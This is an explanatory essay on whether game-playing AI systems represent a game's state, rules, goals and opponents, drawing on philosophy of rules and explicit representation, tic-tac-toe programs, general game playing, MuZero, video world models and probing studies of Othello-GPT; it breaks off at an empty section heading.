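# Do AI systems understand the games they play? Goals, rules and opponents in game-playing machines

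## What it would be to represent a game, and how one can tell

Game-playing programs choose moves in games such as chess, Go, poker and video games. Engineers have written them since the 1950s, partly because a game gives a clear measure of success. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals, in 2016. Programs have since surpassed the best human players at most popular board games.

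A high win rate does not show how a program produces its moves. The program may internally represent the board, the rules and the aim of winning, or it may have a large stock of responses that work against its usual opponents. These can look alike in ordinary matches, and telling them apart requires examining the program's internals, changing the game or searching for weaknesses.

"Does the system understand the game?" is too coarse a question for this purpose, because a system can represent one part of a game and not another. It splits into five:

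- Does the system represent the state? The state is everything about the present position that the rules and the outcome depend on. In chess it includes facts that a photograph of the board would not show, such as whose turn it is and whether a king has already moved and so lost the right to castle.
- Does it represent the rules, meaning which moves the game allows and when the game is over?
- Does it represent the goal, as distinct from whatever has usually come just before a win?
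- Does it represent an opponent? A player can treat the other side's replies as one more feature of the surroundings, like the bounce of a ball, or as the choices of someone trying to win.
- Does it represent the game as one activity among others, with a beginning and an end, and with rules that bind nobody outside it?

### Goals and rules

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known definition of playing a game. In its short form, playing a game is a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Reiland, in *Squid games and the lusory attitude* (2022), sets out the long form as three conditions. First, the player tries to bring about a specific state of affairs, the prelusory goal, which one can describe without mentioning the rules. Second, the player uses only the means that the constitutive rules permit, and those rules prohibit more efficient means in favour of less efficient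 ones. Third, the player accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible, an attitude Suits calls the lusory attitude. In golf, the prelusory goal is a ball in a hole. Carrying the ball there by hand would be quicker, but the rules allow only strokes with a club, and the golfer accepts that restriction in order to play golf.

Suits's conditions cover the goal, the rules and the game as an activity that someone takes up. They leave out the opponent, since a person can play golf alone.

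Philosophers disagree about whether playing a game requires the lusory attitude, which is accepting the rules for the sake of playing. As a counterexample, Reiland argues that the characters in the television series *Squid Game*, who must play children's games on pain of death, do play them without accepting the rules for that reason. On the revised account, someone, not necessarily the player, must put the rules in force to make the game possible. Whether a machine could meet either version of the condition is a separate dispute.

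In the 1960s, the philosopher John Searle distinguished constitutive rules from regulative ones, a distinction that García-Carpintero examines at length in *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*. Regulative rules govern something that people would do anyway, as table manners govern eating. Constitutive rules create the activity they govern. The rules of chess, in Searle's words, "create the possibility of or define that activity". A chess tournament has rules of both sorts. García-Carpintero's example of a regulative rule is the requirement to press the clock with the hand that made the move, and his example of a constitutive rule is the ban on castling while in check.

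García-Carpintero thinks a player can break a constitutive rule and still be playing the game, and examples from baseball and chess support him. The baseball pitcher Gaylord Perry, by general agreement, threw illegal spitballs throughout his career, but it would be odd to say that neither he nor his teammates were ever playing baseball. Under the international laws of chess that García-Carpintero cites, a player loses the game after three violations, so a game must have been under way despite them. Under American rules, an illegal move stands once each player has made ten more moves. One illegal move is therefore weak evidence that a system is not playing chess, or that it represents none of the rules. A clean record can also be weak evidence that a system represents the rules, because a program that can choose only from legal moves supplied by the surrounding software will never break a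 rule, whatever it represents.

### Two programs for tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show how the five questions apply in practice. In *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, Lomont (2024) wrote a program that plays every legal sequence of moves from the empty board to the end of the game. There are 255,168 complete games but only 5,478 distinct positions, because most positions occur many times.

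To choose moves, the program scores every finished board: +1 if X has three in a row, −1 if O has, 0 for a draw. It then works backwards. If it is X's turn, a position takes the highest value among the positions one move further on, and if it is O's turn it takes the lowest:

V(position) = the largest V(next position) when X moves, and the smallest V(next position) when O moves.

The best move is any move that leads to the best value. This procedure is called minimax, and with it the program never loses.

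A lookup table can replace the search program. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame* lists 958 boards on which a game can finish, so 4,520 of the 5,478 positions still need a move. Someone could run the search once, write down its choice for each of those positions, and discard the search. The resulting table of 4,520 boards and moves would make the same move as the search program in every position that can arise. Lomont stored his results in much this way and ran the stored player against an opponent that moved at random. Going first, it won 96,844 games out of 100,000 and drew the rest. Going second, it won 77,579 and again lost none. By treating rotated and mirrored boards as one and leaving out positions that the table's own moves would never lead to, Lomont reduced the table to 96 entries, and it still never loses.

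Someone watching the games could not tell the two programs apart, except perhaps by timing them. Internally, they differ on three of the five questions: the rules, the goal and the opponent. Both hold the state, since the table needs the current board to find the right entry. The search program also has a routine that generates legal moves, a line that scores finished games, and a step that takes the lowest value when the other side is to move. That step is a very thin representation of an opponent, as somebody who always picks the reply that is worst for the program. The table has none of these three parts. Its moves are legal, aim at three in a row and allow for the best defence only because its entries came from a program that had all three. Neither program represents tic-tac-toe as one activity among others.

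Changing the goal of tic-tac-toe so that three in a row loses leaves the possible positions, the legal moves and the final boards unchanged. It changes only the results. Of the 958 finished boards, the 16 draws stay draws and all the others change winner.

A programmer can make the search program play the new game perfectly by swapping +1 and −1 in the scoring line, since the search carries the new values back through the tree. The table has no single line to change. Suppose X holds the top-left and top-middle squares, O holds the middle-left square and the centre, and it is X's turn. The stored move is top right, which used to win immediately and now loses immediately. The bottom-left corner would keep at least a draw. Somebody could correct the entries one by one, but they would have to work out the right moves in the new game without help from the table. The 96-entry version is even harder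 to repair, because a corrected move can lead to positions for which it has no entry.

Some of the old entries remain right by accident. In the new game, the first player can always avoid losing by taking the centre and then answering each move with the square directly opposite. The first player can't complete a line through the centre, because that would take two opposite squares, which always belong to different players. Any other line the first player completed would mirror one the opponent had already completed, so the opponent would already have lost. Lomont's smallest table for the first player, with 22 entries, also opens in the centre, so its opening move alone would make it look as if it had adapted.

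### The queen that came out early

The table conforms to a goal that appears nowhere in it. Philosophers argued about such cases long before neural networks played games well, and their standard example is a chess program. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had proposed that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the head, so that to believe something is to have a symbol with that content playing the right role. In reply, Daniel Dennett described a programmer who said of a rival's program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett wrote that nothing in the program amounted to the sentence "I should get my queen out early", and that the tendency emerged from the rest of the program's workings.

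In current terms, the program had no explicit representation of the policy, meaning a separate internal item that stands for the policy and that the system can consult or change by itself. At most it had a tacit representation, meaning that its behaviour conformed to the policy without such an item.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor replied by separating a program's rules from its data. His theory requires explicit symbols for the data that the rules operate on, such as the board and the pieces. The rules can be implicit, and some must be, because a machine that had to look up a rule before applying any rule could never apply one. Dennett's program surely had explicit symbols for the board, so on this view the early queen is no counterexample. But if rules can be implicit, finding no symbol for a rule does little to show that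 a game program lacks it, and anyone studying the program has to consider how else the rule could be present.

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins 1986) describes several ways a chess program might come to bring its queen out early. The program might contain an instruction to bring out whichever piece currently has the highest rating, in circumstances that tend to arise early. While running, it then constructs the goal of moving the queen, even though nobody wrote that goal down. Cummins sets this case aside as boring. More interestingly, the program might consider its pieces from least to most valuable and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If the scoring favours aggression, which suits the later stages of a game, hardly any opening move will pass, and the program will reach the queen too soon. The cause might also lie partly outside the program. If its tactics for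 controlling the centre are poor, good opponents may exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins says that early deployment is then the opponent's goal.

These mechanisms fit the same description but predict different behaviour. If strong opponents are drawing the queen out, it should stay back against weak ones. If the scoring is the cause, the queen should come out against almost any opponent until a programmer changes the scoring. So a tacit policy can still be something definite, with a location that experiments can find.

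Cummins also considers a program that does contain the line "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Even then, he argues, the program executes the rule without representing it, except in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents the rule "if pulled, stretch". He holds that something can count as knowledge or belief only if it is available as a premise in reasoning and can be revised in light of evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand can be used in this way, unlike an instruction that the program only executes.

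By that standard the tic-tac-toe search program does not represent its goal either, since its scoring line is an instruction. This seems too strict to be the only standard, because it groups the search program with the lookup table, even though only the search program could play the new game after a single edit. But Cummins identifies a real difference, since the programmer has to change the scoring line and the program cannot. A program that read the winning condition from a description at the start of each game, and used that description to choose its moves, would come much closer to representing the goal explicitly.

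The cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed that information is more explicit the less computation a given user needs to extract it. The numeral "5" gives the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does, though someone who has memorised the powers of five may recognise both immediately. By this measure, the two tic-tac-toe programs rank in opposite orders for the best move and the goal. The best move is highly explicit in the table, where finding it takes one lookup, and far less explicit in the search program, which has to work through 549,946 steps of play from an empty board if it has no stored results. The goal is explicit in the search program, but an analyst can recover it from the table only by studying many entries and noticing that the moves tend to complete lines.

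The table has no operation that could do what the analyst does. Steiner makes the general point in *Mental Explicitness* that a representation in a system need not be a representation for the system. Steiner's example is visual processing, most of which a person can never become conscious of. For a game program, the corresponding question is whether any later step in choosing a move uses the information.

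### How game programs work

A chess or Go program still uses tree search, which examines sequences of possible moves and replies, but unlike a tic-tac-toe program, it cannot follow every sequence to the end of the game. Modern programs usually guide the search with neural networks, which are large sets of numerical weights adjusted during training. A policy network proposes moves worth examining, and a value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop early. Many programs improve through self-play. They play against themselves, train their networks on the finished games, and use the improved networks to play the next batch. Sequence models, by contrast, learn to predict the next move in records of games, much as language models learn to predict text. Such a model may never receive a picture of the board, a list of the rules or a statement of what counts as winning.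 When a general language model plays a game, it also relies on a harness, the software that supplies observations, memory and tools.

A sequence model has no hand-written line of code for scoring, and nobody can read its weights the way one reads a program. Training may have produced a world model, which is an internal stand-in for the state of the game and the way moves change it. It may instead have produced only learned statistics, which are regularities in the training games that predict good or legal moves whether or not they match the rules. It may also have produced a shortcut, a cue that went with success in training but has no place in the rules or the goal. Even a network that encodes the parts of a position may not store each part separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes network codes in which many units together represent a structure, and the structure's components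 can be recovered only through further operations on the whole pattern. Researchers therefore need indirect tests, and they mostly use four.

### Four tests

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal activity. Suppose they want to know whether a network that plays tic-tac-toe keeps track of the centre square. They run it on several thousand positions and record one layer's activity for each position as a list of numbers, h. They look for weights W and constants b such that Wh + b gives the highest score to the correct label: empty, X or O. They then test the classifier on positions it has not seen. If it does well, the layer contains information about the square that a simple operation can extract, which counts as fairly explicit on Kirsh's scale.

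But a probe can find information that the system never uses. Lomont's program, for example, stores each board as one number, with the nine squares as digits in base 3. A powerful enough classifier could work out from that number whether X can win on the next move, even though a lookup table uses the number only as an address and never works this out. Because the probe may be doing the computation itself, researchers prefer simple probes and compare the results with those of probes on untrained networks. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may be in another layer or in a code that the probe is too simple to read.

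An intervention tests directly whether a network uses the information it encodes. Researchers change the network's internal activity, for example so that it encodes an O in the centre instead of an X, and see whether the next move suits the altered board. If it does in many positions, the network was using that information to choose its moves. The researchers need to predict specifically how the move will change, because almost any large disturbance will change a network's output, and a changed move by itself may mean only that they have damaged something. Random changes of the same size make a useful comparison. If the intervention has no effect, the network may still be using the information, drawn from a second copy elsewhere in the network.

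How widely an intervention affects play also helps show whether a system represents the game. Changing the scoring line of the tic-tac-toe search program changes its moves throughout the game, in just the way one would predict from the new goal, while changing one entry of the table changes the move in only one position.

In a changed-game test, researchers alter a rule, the goal, the opponent or the layout after training, without changing the system's internals, to see whether play adapts. Reversing the goal of tic-tac-toe was such a test. The test must change one component and keep the others as they were, so that a system with a separate representation of that component would have little to relearn. It does not depend on whether the changed game is still the same game, though one might object that a game with a new goal is a new game, and that failing at it is no evidence about the old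 one. *Individuating games* (Ridge, 2020) discusses the puzzle behind this objection. If its rules and goal define a game, then any change produces a different game, yet people say that chess remained chess when pawns gained the right to advance two squares on their first move. Ridge answers that "chess" can name a social practice that persists while its rules evolve.

How much a failure shows depends on what information the system had. A person who has not heard that three in a row now loses will also play the old way, at least for a game or two. A search program whose scoring line nobody can edit will fail as badly as the table does, although its goal is stored in one place. The failure shows that the system could not use the change. To find out whether it lacked the representation or only a way to update it, researchers have to examine its internals or supply the missing information. Success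 also needs checking, because the new game may resemble something in the training data, or old moves such as opening in the centre may happen to be good in it.

The hostile-opponent test replaces ordinary opponents with one that tries to make the system fail. This attacker may be a person, or a second program that researchers train against a fixed copy of the first. Ordinary opponents try to play well, so they keep producing the kinds of position the system has practised most. An attacker can play moves that look bad if they lead to unfamiliar positions. If a strong program then loses in a way that a beginner would avoid, its usual strength must rest on something narrower than a general grasp of the game. Human champions also fall into traps, though, and one defeat does not show what the program lacks. It might have misjudged the state of the game, learned a poor substitute for the goal,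 or stopped its search a move too soon.

Surviving the attack does not show that a program represents its opponent. The lookup table for ordinary tic-tac-toe cannot lose to any opponent, yet it represents none. A sceptic can confirm that the table never loses by checking every possible game. Go has far too many games to check, so when one attack fails, a better one may still exist.

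## General game players and MuZero: rules supplied and rules learned

Unlike the two tic-tac-toe programs, a general game player can take in a new winning condition by itself. It receives a description of an unfamiliar game and has to play it without further human help. *General Board Game Concepts* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2021) credits Jacques Pitrat with defining the first model of this kind in 1968, for two-player games on rectangular boards. Since 2005, much of the academic work has used Stanford's Game Description Language (GDL), which states rules in logic. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, gets no description of the rules and instead learns from experience how a game is likely to go.

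### Rules as statements of logic

A GDL description covers the initial position, the legal moves, the effects of moves, the end of the game and the payoffs. Strass (2026), in *Game Description Language*, works through tic-tac-toe, whose main lines look roughly like this:

```
init(control(x))
init(cell(R, C, b)) :- index(R) & index(C)
legal(P, mark(R, C)) :- true(control(P)) & true(cell(R, C, b))
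next(cell(R, C, P)) :- true(cell(R, C, b)) & does(P, mark(R, C))
terminal :- line(P)
wins(P) :- line(P)
goal(P, 100) :- wins(P)
```

The sign ":-" means "if", "&" means "and", and capital letters are variables. At the start it is X's turn and every square is blank (b). Player P may mark a square if it is P's turn and the square is blank, and the square then holds P's mark. The game ends when a player has a line. That player wins and scores 100 on a scale from 0 to 100.

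The full description needs more rules than these, because a GDL player can't fill gaps with common sense. Strass points out that marks would vanish from the board after one turn without a rule that keeps them there. The definition of a line must also require that its three marks belong to a player. Otherwise three blank squares would count as a line, and the game would be over before the first move.

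To make three in a row lose, the author of the description replaces the sixth line with this one:

```
wins(P) :- role(P) & line(Q) & distinct(P, Q)
```

Now P wins if a different player, Q, has the line. The legal moves and the end of the game stay as they were, and nobody touches the player. (Strass writes separate payoffs for X and O and has no "wins" line, so in that version the same change means editing four numbers.)

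Cummins's standard for knowledge or belief requires that it be available as a premise and open to revision in light of evidence. A GDL player meets the first requirement because, unlike the tic-tac-toe search program, it reads the goal as data and reasons from it. It doesn't meet the second, since it takes the game description as fixed for the whole match.

GDL players represent opponents less well than they could. The game description gives everyone's payoffs, and therefore what the other players want. But the usual method, as Strass describes it, is to assume that all the others collude to make one's own payoff as low as possible. That assumption is right for tic-tac-toe but wrong for games where the payoffs allow two players to both do well.

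### What generality cost

The annual International General Game Playing Competition began in 2005. According to a 2015 report in IEEE Spectrum, entrants had five or ten minutes to study the rules and one minute for each move. The first generation of programs tried to keep many moves available to themselves and few to their opponents, with limited success. From 2007, a second generation used Monte Carlo tree search. This method plays out many games from the current position, partly at random, and runs more trials of moves that have led to wins. It needs only the game's rules, so it suits general players well.

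Sources disagree about how these programs compare with people. IEEE Spectrum reported that the programs struggled against humans in exhibition matches in 2005 and that humans had never beaten them since. Piette and colleagues wrote in 2021 that humans still tend to do better at general board games, because people notice what a new game has in common with old ones. They cite no matches as evidence. Both could be right if the people in the exhibition matches also had only minutes to learn each game, since a week of practice would remove that handicap.

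IEEE Spectrum did not expect general players to compete with programs built for Go or poker. Part of the reason is that a specialist program's designers can spend years on one game. Another is that general players read the rules in Game Description Language (GDL), and working out legal moves from it by logical inference is slow. Piette and colleagues report that a rival system, Regular Boardgames, got through more than 50 times as many simulated games as GDL in one comparison. GDL also defines each game from scratch. The square boards of chess and draughts are unrelated sets of symbols, so a player can't easily carry over what it learned on one to the other. CadiaPlayer, which won the competition in 2007, 2008 and 2012, reduced this problem slightly by matching game descriptions against templates for square boards and familiar types of piece.

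### Rulebooks turned into programs

Language models can now turn an ordinary rulebook into a fast simulator. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in plain text and records of five playthroughs. The model wrote a Python program with functions to list the legal moves, apply a move, detect the end of the game and return the payoffs, which is roughly what a GDL description specifies. The researchers ran the program on the recorded playthroughs and sent any errors back to the model until the program reproduced every step or the budget ran out. During matches, a Monte Carlo tree search chose each move without further help from the language model, after running 1,000 simulations in the Python program.

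The team tried ten games, four of them invented for the purpose. One opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, which had the same rules and records but chose its moves directly. In the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw, the simulator-based player had these results over 200 games each:

| Game | Won | Drawn | Lost | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
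| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe (invented) | 182 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Small chess variant (invented) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| Quadranto (invented) | 166 | 8 | 26 | 16 |
| Hand of War (invented) | 68 | 14 | 118 | 16 |

The other three games are scored in points. The simulator-based player scored higher than its opponent at bargaining. At Leduc poker it scored higher when moving second and about the same when moving first. At gin rummy it won because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the games. The player's simulators for gin rummy were correct on only about three quarters of the test steps, and it forfeited 94% of its games against a search that used the true rules.

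Lehrach and colleagues summarise this as matching or beating Gemini in nine games out of ten. The forfeits make that weaker evidence about strategy. A player forfeits if it attempts an illegal move or its program crashes, and the software running the matches did not list the legal moves. Gemini forfeited nearly all its matches in the chess variant, backgammon and gin rummy, the three games with the most possible actions (5,555, 1,352 and 241), so part of the problem may have been naming moves in the required form. The wins at Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are better evidence because Gemini played legally and lost. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also well behind current models, which may forfeit less.

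Still, the model that forfeited every game of backgammon had written simulators of the game that got 99.9% of test steps right, so it could write the rules as code but couldn't follow them consistently in play. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in an invented game called FLUX. Agents that learned to play inside a simulator of the written rules won about 79% of their games, while language models working directly from the text won 11%. The paper presents this single-game result as a proof of concept.

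*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to small models, promises strong play only if the simulator is correct, which is hard to be sure of. In backgammon, Lehrach and colleagues' agent won only 15 of 200 games against the same kind of search running on the true rules. They describe the two players as similarly good in all the games without hidden information, which does not fit that result.

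Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows one way a player with a nearly perfect simulator can lose. In a small chess variant, a player wins by capturing the enemy general, with one extra rule: if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the side with more material wins. This rule decided 76 of 3,000 games of random play, about 2.5%, but it decides about half of the games between players that search ahead. A simulator without the rule is right about at least 98% of the states the search visits. But a search that used it scored 40.4% against an opponent with the complete rules, counting draws as half, while two players with the complete rules scored about evenly (49.5%).

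The usual check compares the simulator with a sample of random games, and it can easily miss such a rule. Aguilar Martín's formula for the expected harm is

harm = (loss in playing strength) × (1 − r)^N,

where r is the chance that the rule decides a random game and N is the number of games in the sample. With r = 0.0253 and N = 40, the second factor is about 0.36, so more than a third of such samples contain no trace of the rule. A sample of good play helps more than a larger random one. In another game, which had hidden information, 2,000 random games failed to expose a fault that appeared as soon as Aguilar Martín replaced one of them with a game by a competent program.

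Aguilar Martín also asked a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to write the simulator from a rulebook that left out the extra rule. Nine of 20 attempts passed the check, all with samples in which the rule had never decided a game, and those simulators scored 34.5%. In ten other attempts, the sample included a game decided by the rule, so the code didn't match the records. The model had several chances to correct the code but never worked out the missing rule. With the complete rulebook, all 20 attempts passed. So the model was translating stated rules, whereas some systems in the ARC-AGI-3 games infer a program from play alone. When an explicit simulator is wrong, a person can at least read the code, see which rule is missing and add it.

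### MuZero's substitute for the rules

MuZero's model has no such lines to read. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched with the true rules of each game. MuZero reached the same superhuman level in Go, chess and shogi while searching in a model that it learned together with its policy and value networks. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe three learned functions:

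- The representation function, z = h(s), turns the current position s into a list of numbers, z.
- The dynamics function, (z′, u) = g(z, a), takes those numbers and a move a, and produces the numbers for the next position and a predicted reward, u.
- The prediction function, (p, v) = f(z), gives a probability for each move and an estimate of how well things will turn out, v.

MuZero looks further ahead by applying g repeatedly, so after the first step its search never uses an actual position. In training, the system runs the model alongside part of a recorded game and adjusts it so that the predicted rewards better match the rewards MuZero received, the move probabilities better match the moves its search preferred, and the values better match how the game went on. Training never compares z′ with the real next position, so z need not contain the board. None of the functions lists the legal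 moves or indicates that the game has ended.

The theory of why this might be enough is called value equivalence. Let π be a policy, meaning any way of choosing moves, and let v be any function that gives each state a number. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, start from one step of looking ahead in the real game:

G(π, v, s) = the average of r(s, a) + γv(s′).

Here π chooses the move a in state s, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let M(π, v, s) be the same quantity with the model's rewards and next states in place of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the game, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

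M(π, v, s) = G(π, v, s) for every s, every π in Π and every v in V.

A looser version, proper value equivalence, requires only that each policy in Π has the same long-run value in the model as in the game. Grimm and colleagues prove that if this holds for all policies, an optimal policy in the model is also optimal in the game, even if the model leaves out a great deal. They also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on how far the model departs from proper value equivalence.

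Tic-tac-toe shows what such a model can leave out. Once every row, column and diagonal contains both an X and an O, the game must end in a draw, so the model can predict values correctly without recording who owns which square. A probe for the marks might then find nothing. If a new rule awarded drawn games to whoever held more corners, a model that had discarded the marks would lack the information needed to tell who wins.

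The proof also depends on the model being right about all policies. Grimm and colleagues point out that leaving out a single policy can invalidate the result if that policy is the only optimal one. MuZero learns from its own play, so it has never followed many policies.

He and colleagues tested how much this matters in three single-player tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they compared the rewards that really followed, r, with the rewards that the model predicted, u:

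error = | Σ γ^k r_k − Σ γ^k u_k |, summing over k = 0, …, h − 1.

The error was close to zero over very short sequences and grew as they got longer, even for actions that MuZero itself would choose. It was also larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were badly wrong about the better policies that the same agents reached later. This was less clear in Breakout, perhaps because the researchers looked only five steps ahead.

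He et al. then ran a tree search in the learned model without the policy network's suggestions, estimating outcomes by random play inside the model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did far worse than the same search in the true environment. When they restored the suggestions, searching in the learned model did somewhat better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. They infer that the policy network also keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

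The results show that training of this kind can produce a useful model that is far from a general simulator. None of the three tasks has an opponent, and the results do not show how accurate MuZero's model of Go or chess is. They do suggest how MuZero would fare if three in a row lost at tic-tac-toe. That change only reverses the sign of each reward, so a model with the right values for all policies would still work if those values were negated. A model that is accurate mainly for the moves MuZero makes to win would be least reliable about the moves the new game calls for. This is only a prediction, since He and colleagues did not change the goals of their tasks.

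### Video models that break the rules

MuZero's model can discard the picture as long as it predicts the rewards. Video models of games, by contrast, learn by matching recorded footage, generating the next frames from earlier frames and the player's commands. *StatePlay* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how well such models follow the rules of a *Street Fighter* game. A character can use a special attack, the "super art", only when its skill meter is full, and the round ends when either fighter's health reaches zero.

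One of the models, ReactiveGWM, had further training on 10,000 five-second clips of the game. It followed commands well in tests, carrying out 95% of movement commands and every attack command. But Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that it got the game's mechanics right in only 64% of its clips. In one clip, a fighter with no health left stays standing and keeps attacking, and in another, the losing player celebrates.

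Lin and colleagues trained a model, StatePlay, to predict the timer, health points and skill meters together with the frames, using exact values from the game's memory. It followed commands slightly less often than ReactiveGWM but got the mechanics right in 82% of clips. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the figures were 60% for ReactiveGWM and 78% for StatePlay. The test used 100 clips from one game, with language models as judges, but the difference was large with both judges. The meters appear on the screen, but an almost full bar looks much like a full one, and only a full one allows the special attack. Training a model to match the look of a frame puts little weight on that difference.

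### Whether holding the rules is enough

Weak play is poor evidence that a player lacks the rules or the goal of a game. Four pages of Game Description Language (GDL) are enough to describe chess, and a program that reads them and picks legal moves at random has every rule of the game but plays terribly. People who learned chess yesterday also lose nearly every game, and nobody doubts that they know what checkmate is.

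The random player never uses the payoff lines in the rules file. Those lines represent the goal to anyone who reads the file, but in Steiner's terms they are not a representation for the player. A program that looks only one move ahead does use them. It also plays badly, but if somebody reverses the goal of tic-tac-toe, it immediately stops completing three in a row. Reversing the goal is a better test of whether the program represents it than measuring the program's win rate.

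Understanding chess usually means more than knowing its rules. It includes knowing that a queen is worth more than a knight, or that an exposed king is in danger. These facts follow from the rules, but by Kirsh's measure they are far from explicit in them, because extracting them takes an enormous amount of computation. A general game player that relies on search is given the rules but has to work out such consequences again in every match. MuZero's networks store many consequences of the rules, learned over long training, but nobody can locate a rule in them.

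Unlimited time would not help a general player with the last of the five questions, whether it represents the game as one activity among others. The Stanford computer scientist Michael Genesereth told IEEE Spectrum that the same techniques would extend to any situation with rules, including the analysis of corporate and government regulations. The program would reason from a tax code just as it reasons from the rules of chess, and nothing would mark chess as a game that people can stop playing.

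## Othello-GPT: a board and its rules learned from lists of moves

Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next square in lists of moves from Othello games, such as "C5, C6, D6". It had neither the written rules that a general game player starts from nor the rewards that MuZero learns from. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether it nevertheless learned to represent the board and the rules.

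Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. It starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of one or more enemy discs lies between it and another disc of the player's own colour. Those enemy discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

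If letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, Black starts on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4. Suppose Black opens with C5. The white disc on D5 now lies between C5 and E5, so it turns black. The list of moves includes "C5" but not the flip. To reconstruct the board from the list, one has to work out every flip since the start, and the same disc may change colour many times.

### Predicting legal moves

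*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models. Transformers trained on chess records were already known to predict mostly legal moves, but researchers in that work had not looked for a representation of the board inside the network. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square except the four in the centre. Nothing in the input indicates that C5 is next to C6.

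Li and colleagues trained one version on about 112,000 games from human championships and another on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. On new games, the random-play version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

To check for memorisation, the team trained another version without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it could not have been repeating memorised games. The researchers acknowledge that its training games may still have included many of the same boards. For instance, the openings C5-C6-D6 and D6-C6-C5 lead to the same position.

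### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, got 20.4% of squares wrong even in the best layer of the random-play version. Probes with one extra layer of computation got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the probe was not working out the board from the moves by itself.

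An intervention tested whether the network used this information. The researchers gave it part of a game, chose a square, and changed the activity x in small steps until the probe read a different disc there:

x ← x − α × (gradient of the probe's error with respect to x).

The error measures how far the probe's reading is from the edited board, and α sets the step size. Later layers can partly restore the original disc, so the researchers repeated the edit in five successive layers.

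They compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions, and counted as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 cases, the unedited network averaged 2.68 errors against the edited board. The edit reduced this to 0.12.

In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the edited board, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the strongest result in the original experiment, because the network predicted the right moves for boards that had never occurred, where knowing which moves tend to follow which would be of little help.

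### "Mine" and "yours"

The network stored the board in a simpler way than the failure of the linear probes had suggested. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda describes discovering this in a weekend's work. Nanda noticed a neuron that responded to one pattern of colours on odd-numbered moves and to the same pattern with the colours swapped on even-numbered moves. The network was recording whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white.

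A little algebra shows why the earlier probes failed. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the other player. Let t be +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = m × t.

A linear probe can't multiply two quantities that both vary. If it gets only positions with Black to move, t is constant, so this limit doesn't matter. Nanda's linear probes were indeed nearly perfect when trained on only one player's turns.

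In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) confirmed this with systematic tests on the random-play version. Linear probes were right about 75% of the time for black, white and empty, and 99.6% of the time for mine, yours and empty. The researchers could also edit more simply, turning one of "your" discs into one of "mine" by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity in each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with Li and colleagues' more elaborate method.

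By Kirsh's measure, the board is quite explicit in this network, because a very simple operation extracts it. Recording "mine" and "yours" also saves work, since Othello's rules are the same for both colours and the network can use one procedure for Black's moves and White's.

However, the label "yours" doesn't amount to representing an opponent. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both sides and swaps the labels every turn. The label shows only who owns a disc, not what that player wants or will do next, and the random games contained no goals or plans to learn.

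### A bag of heuristics

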